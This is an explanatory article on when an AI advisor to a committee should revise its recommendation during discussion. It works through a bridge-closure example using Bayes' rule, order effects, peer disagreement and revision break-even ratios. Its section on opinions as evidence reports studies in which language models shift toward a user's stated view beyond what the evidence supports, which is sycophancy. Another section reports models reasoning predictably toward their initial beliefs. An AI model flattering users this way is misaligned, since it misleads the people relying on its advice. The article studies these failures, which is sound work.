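# When an AI Advisor Should Change Its Recommendation During a Group's Deliberation

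## What does an AI advisor to a committee do, and what counts as a changed recommendation?

An AI advisor is a language model that follows a group's discussion and recommends a decision but has no vote. The group may be a company board, a panel of doctors or a city committee, and the recommendation is the option that the advisor tells the group to choose. Committees have long had human advisors of this kind, such as lawyers. Like them, an AI advisor may begin a meeting with one recommendation and end it with another. Sometimes the group should want this change, because someone has supplied a fact that the advisor lacked. But the advisor may also have switched because of who spoke last, because the speaker holds a high office, or because several people made the same point. These cases can look alike to the committee, because the advisor gives fluent reasons for both its old recommendation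 and its new one.

### How a model receives a discussion

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time, according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. To use one in a meeting, somebody has to turn the meeting into text. Speech-recognition software usually writes the transcript and labels each speech with a name and perhaps a job title. Another program adds the meeting papers and an instruction to recommend one of the options. All this text forms the model's context, from which it computes its answer. The context doesn't include tone of voice or whiteboard sketches unless the system also takes in sound or images. If the meeting runs long, the software may replace the early speeches in the context with a summary.

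The model itself doesn't change while the members talk, because training fixed its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns text into answers, before the meeting began. When an advisor "changes its mind", the same model has computed a different answer from a longer text. But the software usually draws each piece of the answer at random, following the model's probabilities, so the same transcript can yield "close the bridge" on one run and "keep it open" on the next. The recommendation can therefore change even if nobody has said anything important since the last one.

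The chair may ask for a recommendation after each speech or only at the end. Asking after each speech produces a series of recommendations, and the earlier ones usually join the transcript, so the model works from its own past answers as well as the speeches. Asking only at the end produces one recommendation and no visible change, though the speeches may have changed the answer just as much. An observer can still approximate the series by asking the model for a recommendation based on the transcript cut off after the first speech, then after the second, and so on.

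Some designs use structured arguments instead of a raw transcript. In *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), one person discusses a policy with simulated stakeholders and experts. A language model sorts each of the person's messages into arguments, requests and questions. It restates each argument as a single point and proposes which earlier point it supports or attacks, and the person confirms or corrects the link. Every argument gets a starting score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes each argument's strength from that score and the strengths of the arguments for and against it, up to the policy claim. This makes it possible to trace a changed verdict to the argument that changed it. The starting scores are more open to doubt, because the scores for the person's own arguments depend on how confident the person claims to be, on a five-level scale. A confident speaker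 therefore counts for more than a hesitant one with the same evidence.

### Advisors, facilitators, voting members and judges

A model can play several parts in a group, and a changed answer means something different in each. A facilitator helps the members find a position they can share. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that Vasileiou and colleagues describe as a mediator, combines many people's views into one statement. Its draft is meant to change whenever the members' opinions do, but it would be a fault for an advisor's recommendation to do the same. A voting member's choice counts toward the result. A debate judge hears two sides argue under agreed rules and names the winner.

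Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, sorted 113 papers on decisions supported by language models into 17 roles. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers. The role nearest to an advisor is the one they label "second opinion": the model receives much the same information as the human decision-maker and gives its own view. Designers can tell the model what the human thinks or keep it from the model, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that a human judgement, or the authority behind it, may slant the model's answer. In a meeting that choice mostly disappears, since the transcript consists largely of what the members think. They list only four papers under this role, against eleven for the "consensus generator", which is close to a facilitator. (Their "judge" grades the output of language models and has little to do with debates.)

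Outside research, boards and governments have started to use such systems, though often for more limited tasks than advising. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, was trying out an AI system in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. Pippa Begg, who runs the firm that supplies it, described a later stage when the system could almost interrupt a meeting to disagree.

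The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more formal role. In June 2025 the Dubai Media Office announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved an adviser system with 32 specialised AI assistants to analyse policies and legislation and provide recommendations (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

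In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system named SKAI as a voting member of its board, a role that goes beyond advice. The government's account of SKAI's first meeting is *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). The only contributions it attributes to SKAI are procurement figures, including a 75% rise in purchases from domestic producers. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI voted on every item. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

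The regulator's objection reflects the usual legal position. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) explains that directors must be natural persons in most jurisdictions. The law generally limits AI to advising or observing, and the human directors keep the responsibility. An advisor without a vote can still decide a matter. Birchall quotes a fund-services executive who says that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, and a recommendation that breaks a tie has the same effect as a casting vote. Executives may also be inclined to follow an AI's recommendation. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells AI products, so the figure deserves some caution.

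Public accounts describe what these systems supply to a meeting but include little about how the advice changes as members speak. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments.

### Four things that can change

For example, a city committee might have to decide whether to close an old bridge. The decision depends mainly on whether the bridge has a serious defect. The advisor reads the meeting papers, puts the chance of such a defect at 0.30, and recommends keeping the bridge open.

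That advice has four parts. The 0.30 is the advisor's credence, the probability it gives to the claim on which the decision depends. "Keep it open" is its recommendation. Its stated confidence is how sure it conveys that it is, for instance by calling itself "fairly confident" that the bridge should stay open. The fourth part is the reasons it gives, such as a satisfactory inspection two years ago. Any of the four can change while the others stay the same.

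The advisor's recommendation depends on whether its credence is above or below the decision threshold, the credence at which the better option changes. Closing a sound bridge would reduce the city's trade and force long detours, while leaving a defective one open could kill people. A short calculation based on the harms of these two mistakes gives the threshold. If the advisor is right to recommend keeping the bridge open at a credence of 0.30 that it is defective, the threshold must be above 0.30.

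If a member then produces a clean inspection report from last month and the credence falls to 0.10, the advisor has learned a good deal, but its recommendation stays the same. A rise in the credence that stopped short of the threshold would also leave the recommendation unchanged. Anyone who logged only the recommendations would wrongly conclude that the advisor had ignored the evidence.

Conversely, the recommendation can change while the advisor's credence stays the same. Suppose the bus company offers to run a free shuttle over the next bridge, so that closing this one would do much less harm. That lowers the threshold for recommending closure. If the threshold falls below 0.30, the advisor should recommend closing the bridge, even though it has learned nothing new about the bridge's condition and its credence is still 0.30.

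Stated confidence is easy to mistake for credence. An advisor with a low credence in the defect can be highly confident that the bridge should stay open, while one whose credence is close to the threshold should be unsure which option is better. After a sharp remark from the chair, the advisor may also soften "I recommend" to "you may wish to consider" even though its credence is still 0.30. A language model's credence can't be read directly. An observer can ask the model for a number, compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, or ask the same question many times and count the answers, but these methods may give different results.

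Of the four, the reasons are the least dependable guide to what happened. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision. Chappidi and colleagues found that many of the papers in which a model explained a prediction did not evaluate or discuss faithfulness. If the advisor switches to "close" after an engineer and a senior official have both spoken for closing, and it cites the engineer's data, the citation does not show which speech caused the switch.

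One way around this is to compute the recommendation from the reasons. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches a medical case in which a system recommends a drug based on two arguments, that the symptoms match a certain condition and that the drug treats that condition well. A physician adds a third argument, that this patient has a contraindication (a circumstance that makes the drug unsafe). This counters the second argument, so when a separate program recomputes the result, the recommendation may change to avoiding the drug. The cause of the change is then visible. But the paper describes a vision, and it acknowledges that existing prototypes work only in constrained settings. With an ordinary language model, the committee gets a recommendation and an explanation, and has to find out by other means whether the reasons in the explanation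 produced the recommendation.

An advisor changes its recommendation when it advises a different option, such as "close it" instead of "keep it open". A softer tone does not count, nor does a change in credence that doesn't cross the threshold. The change is warranted if the information available at the time justified it, even if the new answer proves wrong. For example, if the advisor switches to "close it" on strong evidence of a defect, the change is warranted even if workers later open up the deck and find sound steel.

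### Four speeches about the bridge

The committee begins its discussion with the advisor at 0.30 and in favour of keeping the bridge open.

An engineer speaks first and reports a sensor reading from under the deck that points to a defect. How much more likely is such a reading if the bridge is defective than if it is sound, and is the difference large enough to raise the credence above the threshold?

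The director of the city's works department speaks next and says that the bridge is safe, but gives no reasons. The director may have seen reports that nobody else in the room has seen, or may simply want to avoid the expense of a closure. Is the director's position, by itself, any reason to believe the claim?

Then a committee member says a bus driver once felt the deck sway, and repeats the story twice before the meeting ends. If the first telling raised the advisor's credence a little, should the second and third raise it further?

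Finally, another member responds to the engineer that sensors of this type sometimes give the same reading when nothing is wrong. The advisor then has to judge how much weight the reading still deserves. The timing of the rebuttal also matters. The advisor receives it just before the chair asks for a recommendation, and might have given it more or less weight earlier in the meeting. The four speeches also may not include everything the people in the room know about the bridge.

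The advisor ought to respond to argument quality, provisionally defined here as how much an argument's content bears on whether the claim is true. Persuasiveness is how much the argument actually influences the people who hear it. An engineer who mumbles through a table of readings may offer a high-quality argument that persuades no one. The bus driver's story is vivid and memorable, but it may hardly bear on the claim, since the decks of sound bridges sway too. A high-quality argument can still support a false claim, as when it relies on a reading from a reliable sensor that happens to be wrong.

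The definition leaves out normative arguments. Vasileiou and colleagues' system labels every argument as empirical (about how things are), predictive (about what a policy would cause) or normative (about what ought to be done). A member who argues that the city owes more to the people who walk under the bridge than to those who drive over it makes a normative argument. This argument has no bearing on whether the defect exists, so by the definition it has no quality, but it may be a good reason to weigh the two mistakes differently and so to move the threshold. The four speeches are about the bridge's condition, so the definition covers them. Applying it to a real transcript is harder, because the people who rate an argument's quality can themselves be persuaded.

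## When does a new argument justify a new recommendation?

A new argument justifies a new recommendation if, correctly weighed, it moves the advisor's credence or the decision threshold enough to put the credence on the other side of the threshold. Checking this requires estimates of how bad each mistake would be and how strongly the argument bears on the claim, which people in meetings rarely put into numbers. Using invented numbers for both, we can work out the bridge case in a short calculation.

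### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the committee agrees to rate the harm of closing a sound bridge at 2 and the harm of leaving a defective one open at 3, in any unit. (A committee that feared a collapse with many deaths would choose a far larger second number.) Let p be the advisor's credence that the bridge has a serious defect. Closing the bridge is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected harm is 2 × (1 − p). Keeping it open is a mistake only if it is defective, so the expected harm is 3 × p. Closing is the better option when 3 × p is greater than 2 × (1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.40. The advisor's starting credence of 0.30 is below this decision threshold.

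In general, the threshold is the cost of an unnecessary closure divided by the sum of the two costs. For instance, if the bus company's free shuttle cuts the cost of an unnecessary closure from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/4.

### Weighing the sensor reading

Bayes' rule gives the new credence after a piece of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then one multiplication:

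new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose sensors like the engineer's give this reading on 60% of defective bridges and 20% of sound ones. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 3/7 to 9/7, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.56 (9/16). That is above 0.40, so the advisor should switch to "close".

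Counting bridges gives the same answer. Among 1,000 bridges like this one, 300 are defective and 180 of those produce the reading. Of the 700 sound bridges, 140 produce it too. So 180 of the 320 bridges with the reading are defective.

Then the other member shows that damp weather triggers the same sensor reading on 40% of sound bridges, twice as many as the engineer assumed. The likelihood ratio drops to 60/40, or 1.5. The advisor should go back to the original odds of 3/7 and multiply by 1.5 instead of 3. This gives a credence of 0.39, just below the threshold, so the advisor should return to "keep it open".

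The advisor has reversed itself twice within a few minutes, and both changes were warranted, so counting reversals is a poor way to judge its stability. To raise the probability from 0.30 to the threshold, an argument needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.56, because the odds must rise from 3/7 to 2/3. A weaker argument can't by itself justify closing the bridge, however well the speaker puts it. At 0.39 the expected costs are almost the same (1.22 for closing the bridge and 1.17 for keeping it open), so the advisor should tell the committee that the choice is close.

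*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this sort of updating, using a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the other three showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Each red result from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one, rather than a particular other button, by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and so did the best models. When models reasoned at length before answering, they lost far less through faulty conclusions, and several drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. The models were still worse than people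 at choosing which button to press next.

This is encouraging, but unlike in the game, the probabilities are seldom given in a meeting. An advisor has to estimate how often damp weather causes a false sensor reading. An error in the likelihood ratio distorts the result as much as an error in the multiplication and is much harder to detect.

### Arguments that bring no new data

Some good arguments contain no new facts. For example, a member might point out that the inspection two years ago covered the bridge's deck but not its supports, as page 14 of the meeting papers shows. The advisor already had page 14 but had treated the clean inspection as evidence about the whole bridge.

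Suppose the odds of a defect were 6 to 7 leaving the inspection aside, and the advisor halved them to 3 to 7 because of the inspection. If the likely defects are all in the supports, the inspection has almost no bearing on them, so halving the odds was an error. Correcting it returns the odds to 6 to 7, a credence of 0.46. The advisor should now recommend closing the bridge, even though everything it has been told was already in its papers.

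The textbook version of Bayes' rule doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, one who already sees everything that follows from the information it has. People and language models are not logically omniscient, so an argument can help by exposing a mistake or drawing out an implication that the advisor had missed. The sensor reading and the page-14 argument both justify a change, but "keep it open" was the right advice on the information available before the engineer spoke, whereas it was already the wrong advice before the member mentioned page 14.

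The member's motives matter less here than they would for testimony, because anyone can check page 14 of the papers. An argument can deserve weight even if the person making it began with the conclusion and then looked for support. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describes once believing that a listener should ignore such arguments, but that would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof if its author had never looked for a refutation. Most arguments are weaker than proofs, though, and partisans do select them, so Demski suggests comparing a partisan's case with the case one would expect such a person to be able to make. If the contractor hoping to build a new bridge argues for closing the old one, a stronger case than expected should raise the advisor's credence that the old bridge is defective, and a weaker one should lower it, even if each point in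 it slightly suggests a defect.

### When the order of the evidence can matter

If the evidence itself stays the same, its order can't affect the final credence. Let H be the claim that the bridge is defective, and let A and B be two pieces of evidence. Taking A first and then B gives:

new odds = old odds × [P(A given H) / P(A given not-H)] × [P(B given A and H) / P(B given A and not-H)]

= old odds × [P(A and B given H) / P(A and B given not-H)]

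"A and B" is the same as "B and A", so taking B first leads to the same last line. The proof works even if A and B aren't independent, because the weight of the second piece is calculated given the first.

Suppose the remark about damp weather had come before the engineer's report. The remark alone is not evidence about this bridge, so the credence would have stayed at 0.30. The reading would then have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raised the credence to 0.39. The final credence is the same as before, but the recommendation never changes. Order can therefore affect how often a perfect advisor changes its recommendation during a meeting, but not its final recommendation.

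The proof assumes fixed evidence, but moving a speech sometimes changes the evidence. For example, "That proves nothing" challenges the sensor if it follows the engineer's speech and the director if it follows the director's. A speaker may also say different things depending on who has already spoken. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if consulted first but a wild one if consulted second, out of offence at not being first. Similarly, a junior engineer who calls the bridge unsafe after the director has called it safe has shown a willingness to contradict a superior, which may make the warning more credible.

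Economists have also studied information that comes without numbers, such as "a defect in the supports is at least as likely as one in the deck". *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) builds a theory for such statements. Its main axiom requires order to be irrelevant only when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other. The proof above can meet a much stronger requirement.

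The most discussed exception arises when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the speech-recognition software garbles the engineer's report, so that the advisor can't tell whether the sensor gave the warning reading. Bayes' rule can't be applied directly to a reading that only probably occurred. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditionalisation. The advisor calculates its credence in the defect twice, once supposing that the sensor gave the reading and once that it did not. It then averages the two results, weighting each by how probable it thinks that case is. With the original figures for the sensor, the two results are 0.56 and 0.18. If the advisor thinks it 80% probable that the sensor gave the reading, its credence in the defect is 0.49, and it should recommend closing.

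Suppose a second, poorer recording leads the advisor to put that probability at 50%. The rule then gives a credence of 0.37, and the advisor should recommend keeping the bridge open. If the recordings had come in the reverse order, the probability would have ended at 80%, and the advisor should have recommended closing it. The recommendation depends on the order because the last input replaces the earlier one.

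Some philosophers took this as a flaw in Jeffrey's rule. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the answer to Rudolf Carnap, who pointed out in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a revised probability reflects all the evidence so far, not only the latest piece. A recording that lowers a listener's probability from 80% to 50% is evidence against the reading, while one that raises it from 32% (the advisor's starting figure, given the sensor's error rates) to 50% is evidence for it. Describing both as "the recording that gives 50%" treats opposite evidence as the same.

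In 1978 Hartry Field showed how to avoid the confusion by describing each experience by the factor it applies to the odds. Going from 32% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 2.1, and a recording with that factor has the same effect on the odds whether it comes first or last. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, showed more generally that if identical learning means identical factors, successive revisions give the same result in any order. Daniel Garber objected to Field's version in 1980 that if a given experience always had the same factor, repeating it would drive the probability towards 1. The same objection applies to an advisor that raises its credence each time the committee member repeats the bus driver's story.

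Marc Lange offered a different defence in 2000, which *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) summarises and disputes. Lange argued that reversing the order of the probabilities doesn't simply reverse the order of the experiences behind them, so the failure doesn't show that the rule mishandles experience. Cassell replies that if this is so, the fault lies instead in the kind of input the rule takes. Whoever is right, an advisor should record how much each speech counts for or against the claim, because the advisor's credence after each speech also reflects everything that came before it.

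Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the standard rule is too rigid when an advisor learns how something came to be true as well as that it is true. The sensor's reading could come from a crack or from damp, and a member's explanation may change the advisor's view of which is likelier. One remedy within Bayes' rule is to treat "a reading caused by a crack" and "a reading caused by damp" as separate possibilities from the start, but this requires the advisor to have thought of damp.

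### Changes that somebody could have predicted

Before the engineer speaks, the advisor can already work out how the sensor's result could change its credence. With the original figures, the chance of a warning reading is 0.32, and that result would raise the credence from 0.30 to 0.56. The chance of no warning is 0.68, and that result would lower the credence to 0.18. The probability-weighted average of the two new credences is 0.30, the current credence. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general algebra: the possible rise multiplied by its probability equals the possible fall multiplied by its probability. The credences of a consistent Bayesian reasoner therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

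The direction of the next change can still be quite predictable. In the example, the advisor has a 68% chance of becoming less worried. Demski gives the case of a universal law that one mostly believes. The next observation will almost certainly fit the law and raise one's confidence slightly. A counterexample is very unlikely but would destroy that confidence, and on average this offsets the small rise. Likewise, an advisor does nothing wrong by lowering its credence in a defect slightly after each month without an incident.

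The *average* change should not be predictable. Suppose the chair has noticed over many meetings that the advisor's credence in a problem drops by 0.10 on average when the works director is due to speak last. If the director's speeches justify that drop on average, the advisor should have lowered its credence as soon as it saw the speaking order. If they don't, the drop is a mistake. Either way, the advisor's credence is wrong at some point in the meeting, and the chair can tell without knowing anything about bridges.

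*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test. Six language models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and scored how strongly it supported the claim at each stage. The researchers then measured whether a model's starting belief predicted how its belief changed. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the more a model favoured a claim at the start, the more its belief moved towards the claim. The effect was weakest in forecasting, where each extra unit of starting belief predicted a further shift of about 0.04 per reasoning step, and strongest on the contested opinions, where the figure was about 0.10.

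However, a reasoner can show this pattern without biased reasoning. If a model's first impressions are too cautious, careful thought should make them more extreme, and an outsider who sees many questions will be able to predict the change. The theorem is about what the reasoner itself expects, so a test across many questions also depends on how well calibrated the starting beliefs are. But in the forecasting questions, set-ups with more predictable changes also made worse predictions, which counts against this innocent explanation. He and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025 reasoning alone, without new outside evidence. Their result is a reason to be wary of an advisor that reasons its way to more confidence in its first recommendation, but it is little evidence of how one would react to the engineer.

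Repeated questioning can also change an AI's answer even when nobody has made an argument. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in the context. The average probabilities of the answers drifted over roughly the first five rounds and then settled. When the context already contained five answers the model had given independently, the drift mostly disappeared. A chair who asks for a recommendation after every speech, and leaves the answers in the transcript, may therefore see an early shift that no speech caused. The model can also settle on a wrong answer, so a stable recommendation is not necessarily right.

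Frequent large swings are suspicious too, even if they cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, by as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the credence. At a credence of 0.30, uncertainty is 0.21 and can't fall below zero, so the expected movement over the whole meeting can't exceed 0.21. An advisor that moves between 0.30 and 0.56 four times has a total movement of about 0.27. One such meeting could be chance, but if the average over many meetings exceeds the limit, the advisor is overreacting to what it hears.

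*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes and disputes the philosopher Kevin Dorst's view that predictable change can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning hard to interpret. Much of what people say in meetings is ambiguous in this sense. But even if Dorst is right, ambiguity doesn't justify an advisor reliably drifting towards the last speaker, because the last speaker's evidence is no more ambiguous than the first's.

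### What a disagreement is worth

The advisor should not ignore the works director's bare statement that the bridge is safe, since people often know things that they can't or won't explain. It should ask how much more likely the director would be to say "safe" if the bridge were sound than if it were defective. If the director would say it of 90% of sound bridges and 60% of defective ones, the statement lowers the advisor's credence that the bridge is defective from 0.30 to 0.22. If the director would say it regardless of the bridge's condition, the credence stays at 0.30.

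Philosophers have concentrated on a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past each work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill evenly. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Most people agree that both should become much less confident in their answers until someone redoes the calculation.

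Conciliating means moving towards the other person's view. The case for it is that, before doing the sum, neither friend could fairly have said that their own answer was more likely to be right if they disagreed. All that has changed is that each now has an answer, and using it to dismiss the other person's assumes the point in dispute. Adam Elga added in 2007 that people who always sided with themselves would count themselves right and the peer wrong after each disagreement. After enough disagreements, they could conclude that they were the better judge without any independent evidence.

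Thomas Kelly has made the best-known case against always splitting the difference. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.30, and one member reads it correctly while another misreads it and arrives at 0.70. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.50 and recommend closing the bridge. They now appear equally justified, though one reasoned well and the other badly, because the method considers only what each of them thinks the evidence supports and ignores what it actually supports. Kelly holds that peers' opinions are part of the evidence and can justify some change in credence, but don't cancel the rest of the evidence.

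Demski takes a position between the two. If people who disagree all moved their views towards each other's, they would do better on average than if they all kept their original views. But this is a crude policy, and it prevents them from doing even better by examining the details.

That seems right for a committee's advisor, because a group can usually look into a disagreement. The friends in the restaurant can redo the calculation on paper. The advisor can check its own calculation, or ask the director what the claim is based on. Until then, an unexplained disagreement with a competent person is a reason to be less confident. If the advisor confirms its answer with a check that any mistake by the other person could not have affected, it has a reason to stand firm that doesn't assume it was right. If the director replies that the opinion comes entirely from the inspection report in the meeting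 papers, the advisor should stop counting the opinion separately, because it has already counted the report.

If conciliating is appropriate, the advisor also needs a way to combine the numbers. Simply averaging with each speaker in turn is seriously flawed because it produces a recency effect, giving the last speaker the most weight. Suppose two members have equal standing with the advisor, and one puts the chance of a defect at 0.80 while the other puts it at 0.20. If the advisor starts at 0.30 and the member at 0.80 speaks first, it moves to 0.55 and then to 0.375, and it recommends keeping the bridge open. If the member at 0.20 speaks first, it moves to 0.25 and then to 0.525, and it recommends closing the bridge.

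Multiplying the odds avoids this. The first member's odds are 4 to 1 and the second's are 1 to 4, so they cancel, and the advisor stays at 0.30 in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a broader result for a reasoner who hears opinions on two different claims and uses Jeffrey's rule to carry their effects to other beliefs. Among rules that treat the two parties alike and meet three other mild conditions, only multiplying guarantees that the order will not matter. Averaging and multiplying can give quite different answers: for a reader at 40% who meets an equally competent columnist at 80%, averaging gives 60% and multiplying gives about 73%.

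But multiplying treats each opinion as fresh evidence. Two people who are both at 80% would both move to 94%, which makes sense if they learned different things but is a bad mistake if they got their information from the same newspaper. Pettigrew and Weisberg agree that somebody who can work out what another person's opinion shows should apply Bayes' rule to it, and they offer multiplication for cases where that is too hard.

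Sycophancy is also hard to study because opinions can be evidence. A model that moves towards a user's view may be flattering the user or treating the view as information. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two by asking a model for its starting credence in a claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its final credence. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the final credence should have been, given the model's other estimates. They also compare the model's answers when nobody gives an opinion, when an unnamed third party gives one, and when the user gives the same one. An extra shift for the user is hard to justify if the user has no special knowledge. They found such shifts across several models and three kinds of task. Where a model already overreacted to evidence, the user's opinion usually made the error worse.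 The method needs no correct answers, so it suits questions whose answers a committee will never learn. However, a model can pass with badly wrong estimates if they are consistent with each other.

### How selective an advisor has to be

The discussion so far concerns single changes. A committee choosing an advisor also needs to know whether the advisor's habit of changing its recommendation does more good than harm. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tests how models react when an expert disagrees and gives a simple formula for questions with two possible answers.

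Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let h be the share of those right answers that the model later abandons, which are its harmful revisions, and let b be the share of its wrong answers that it later corrects. Revising loses a × h of all answers and gains (1 − a) × b. Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − a) × b is greater than a × h, or in other words:

b / h > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right at first and then abandons 5% of its right answers, losing 4.5 on average. To come out ahead, it must correct more than 45% of its 10 wrong answers, which is more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

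| First answers right | Break-even ratio | Wrong answers it must correct if it abandons 5% of right ones | Share of right answers it can abandon before no gain is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | more than 7.5% | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | more than 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | more than 45% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | more than 95% | 5.3% |

The last column follows from the fact that a model can gain accuracy only by correcting its mistakes. A model that starts out more accurate has fewer mistakes to correct, so it can abandon only a smaller share of its right answers before its accuracy falls. A model that is right 95% of the time and abandons 6% of its right answers under pressure will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

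The formula is Bayes' rule in another form. Before any discussion, the odds that the advisor's answer is right are a to (1 − a). If the advisor then produces a different answer, the change is evidence that the first answer was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of b/h. The new answer is more likely to be right than the old one only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a).

However, accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, while the bridge committee considers a missed defect worse than an unnecessary closure. If an advisor's revisions added one unnecessary closure for every missed defect they prevented, its accuracy would stay the same, but the city would save 1 unit of cost each time. The break-even ratio is also an average. Even if an advisor's overall accuracy is 90%, it should require much stronger arguments to change an answer it is nearly certain of than to change one it is unsure of.

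## How does the order of speeches affect people and AI models?

A perfect Bayesian reasoner ends with the same credence whatever order the evidence comes in, but people and language models often don't. Psychologists call the effect primacy when the first thing heard gets extra weight, and recency when the last thing does. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, point out that English criminal procedure lets the defendant speak last before the verdict. In American federal trials, the prosecution usually argues first and gives a final rebuttal after the defence responds.

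### How people adjust their beliefs

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential theory of order effects, the belief-adjustment model. Its central idea, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, is that people anchor on their current belief and then adjust it according to how strongly the next item supports or undermines it. As a formula:

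new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is the person's impression of the new item, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w is the weight of the adjustment. If the task is to decide whether items support or contradict a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to +1. If the task is to estimate a quantity, R is the old belief, so each new figure moves the estimate closer to that figure.

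When items support or oppose a claim, the weight w also depends on the old belief. It is proportional to the old belief for an opposing item and to the distance between the old belief and 1 for a supporting item. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which a stronger belief falls more after negative information and rises less after positive information.

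Suppose a committee member starts with a belief of 0.30 that the bridge is defective. The member hears a sensor report with a strength of +0.5 and a clean inspection with a strength of −0.5, and both constants of proportionality are 1. If the sensor report comes first, the belief rises to 0.65 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), and the inspection then halves it to 0.325. If the inspection comes first, the belief falls to 0.15, and the sensor report raises it to 0.575. With a threshold of 0.40 for closing the bridge, the member would keep it open in the first case and close it in the second.

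With these weights, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 here), whatever the starting belief. It therefore grows as the items become more strongly opposed. If both items support the claim, the gap disappears, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt and the total removed is the same in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts one piece at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed that conflicting evidence produces recency, and that the effect is larger when the items are further apart in perceived value. Recency persisted after people were trained in the task.

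Someone who judges only at the end, rather than updating after every item, may anchor on the first item and adjust once for the general impression left by the rest. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this to produce primacy, where early items get more weight, in short, simple tasks. An older experiment, *Number averaging behavior* (1970), fits that prediction, since people who saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end gave more weight to the early ones. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update as they go in complex tasks, even if nobody asks them to, because holding everything in memory for one final judgement is too demanding.

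| Task | Predicted effect when people judge after each item | Predicted effect when people judge only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Recency | Recency |

Studies of legal evidence have found both primacy and recency effects. Qiao and Lagnado suspected the difference might come from how experimenters asked for judgements. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after each set of four.

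In the group that judged piece by piece, people who heard the prosecution last put the probability of guilt at 67% on average, and those who heard the defence last put it at 48%. The order also affected their verdicts. In the group that judged whole sets, the order made no significant difference, which contradicts the prediction of recency in complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people built a single story, and that a story's coherence depends little on which side's evidence came first.

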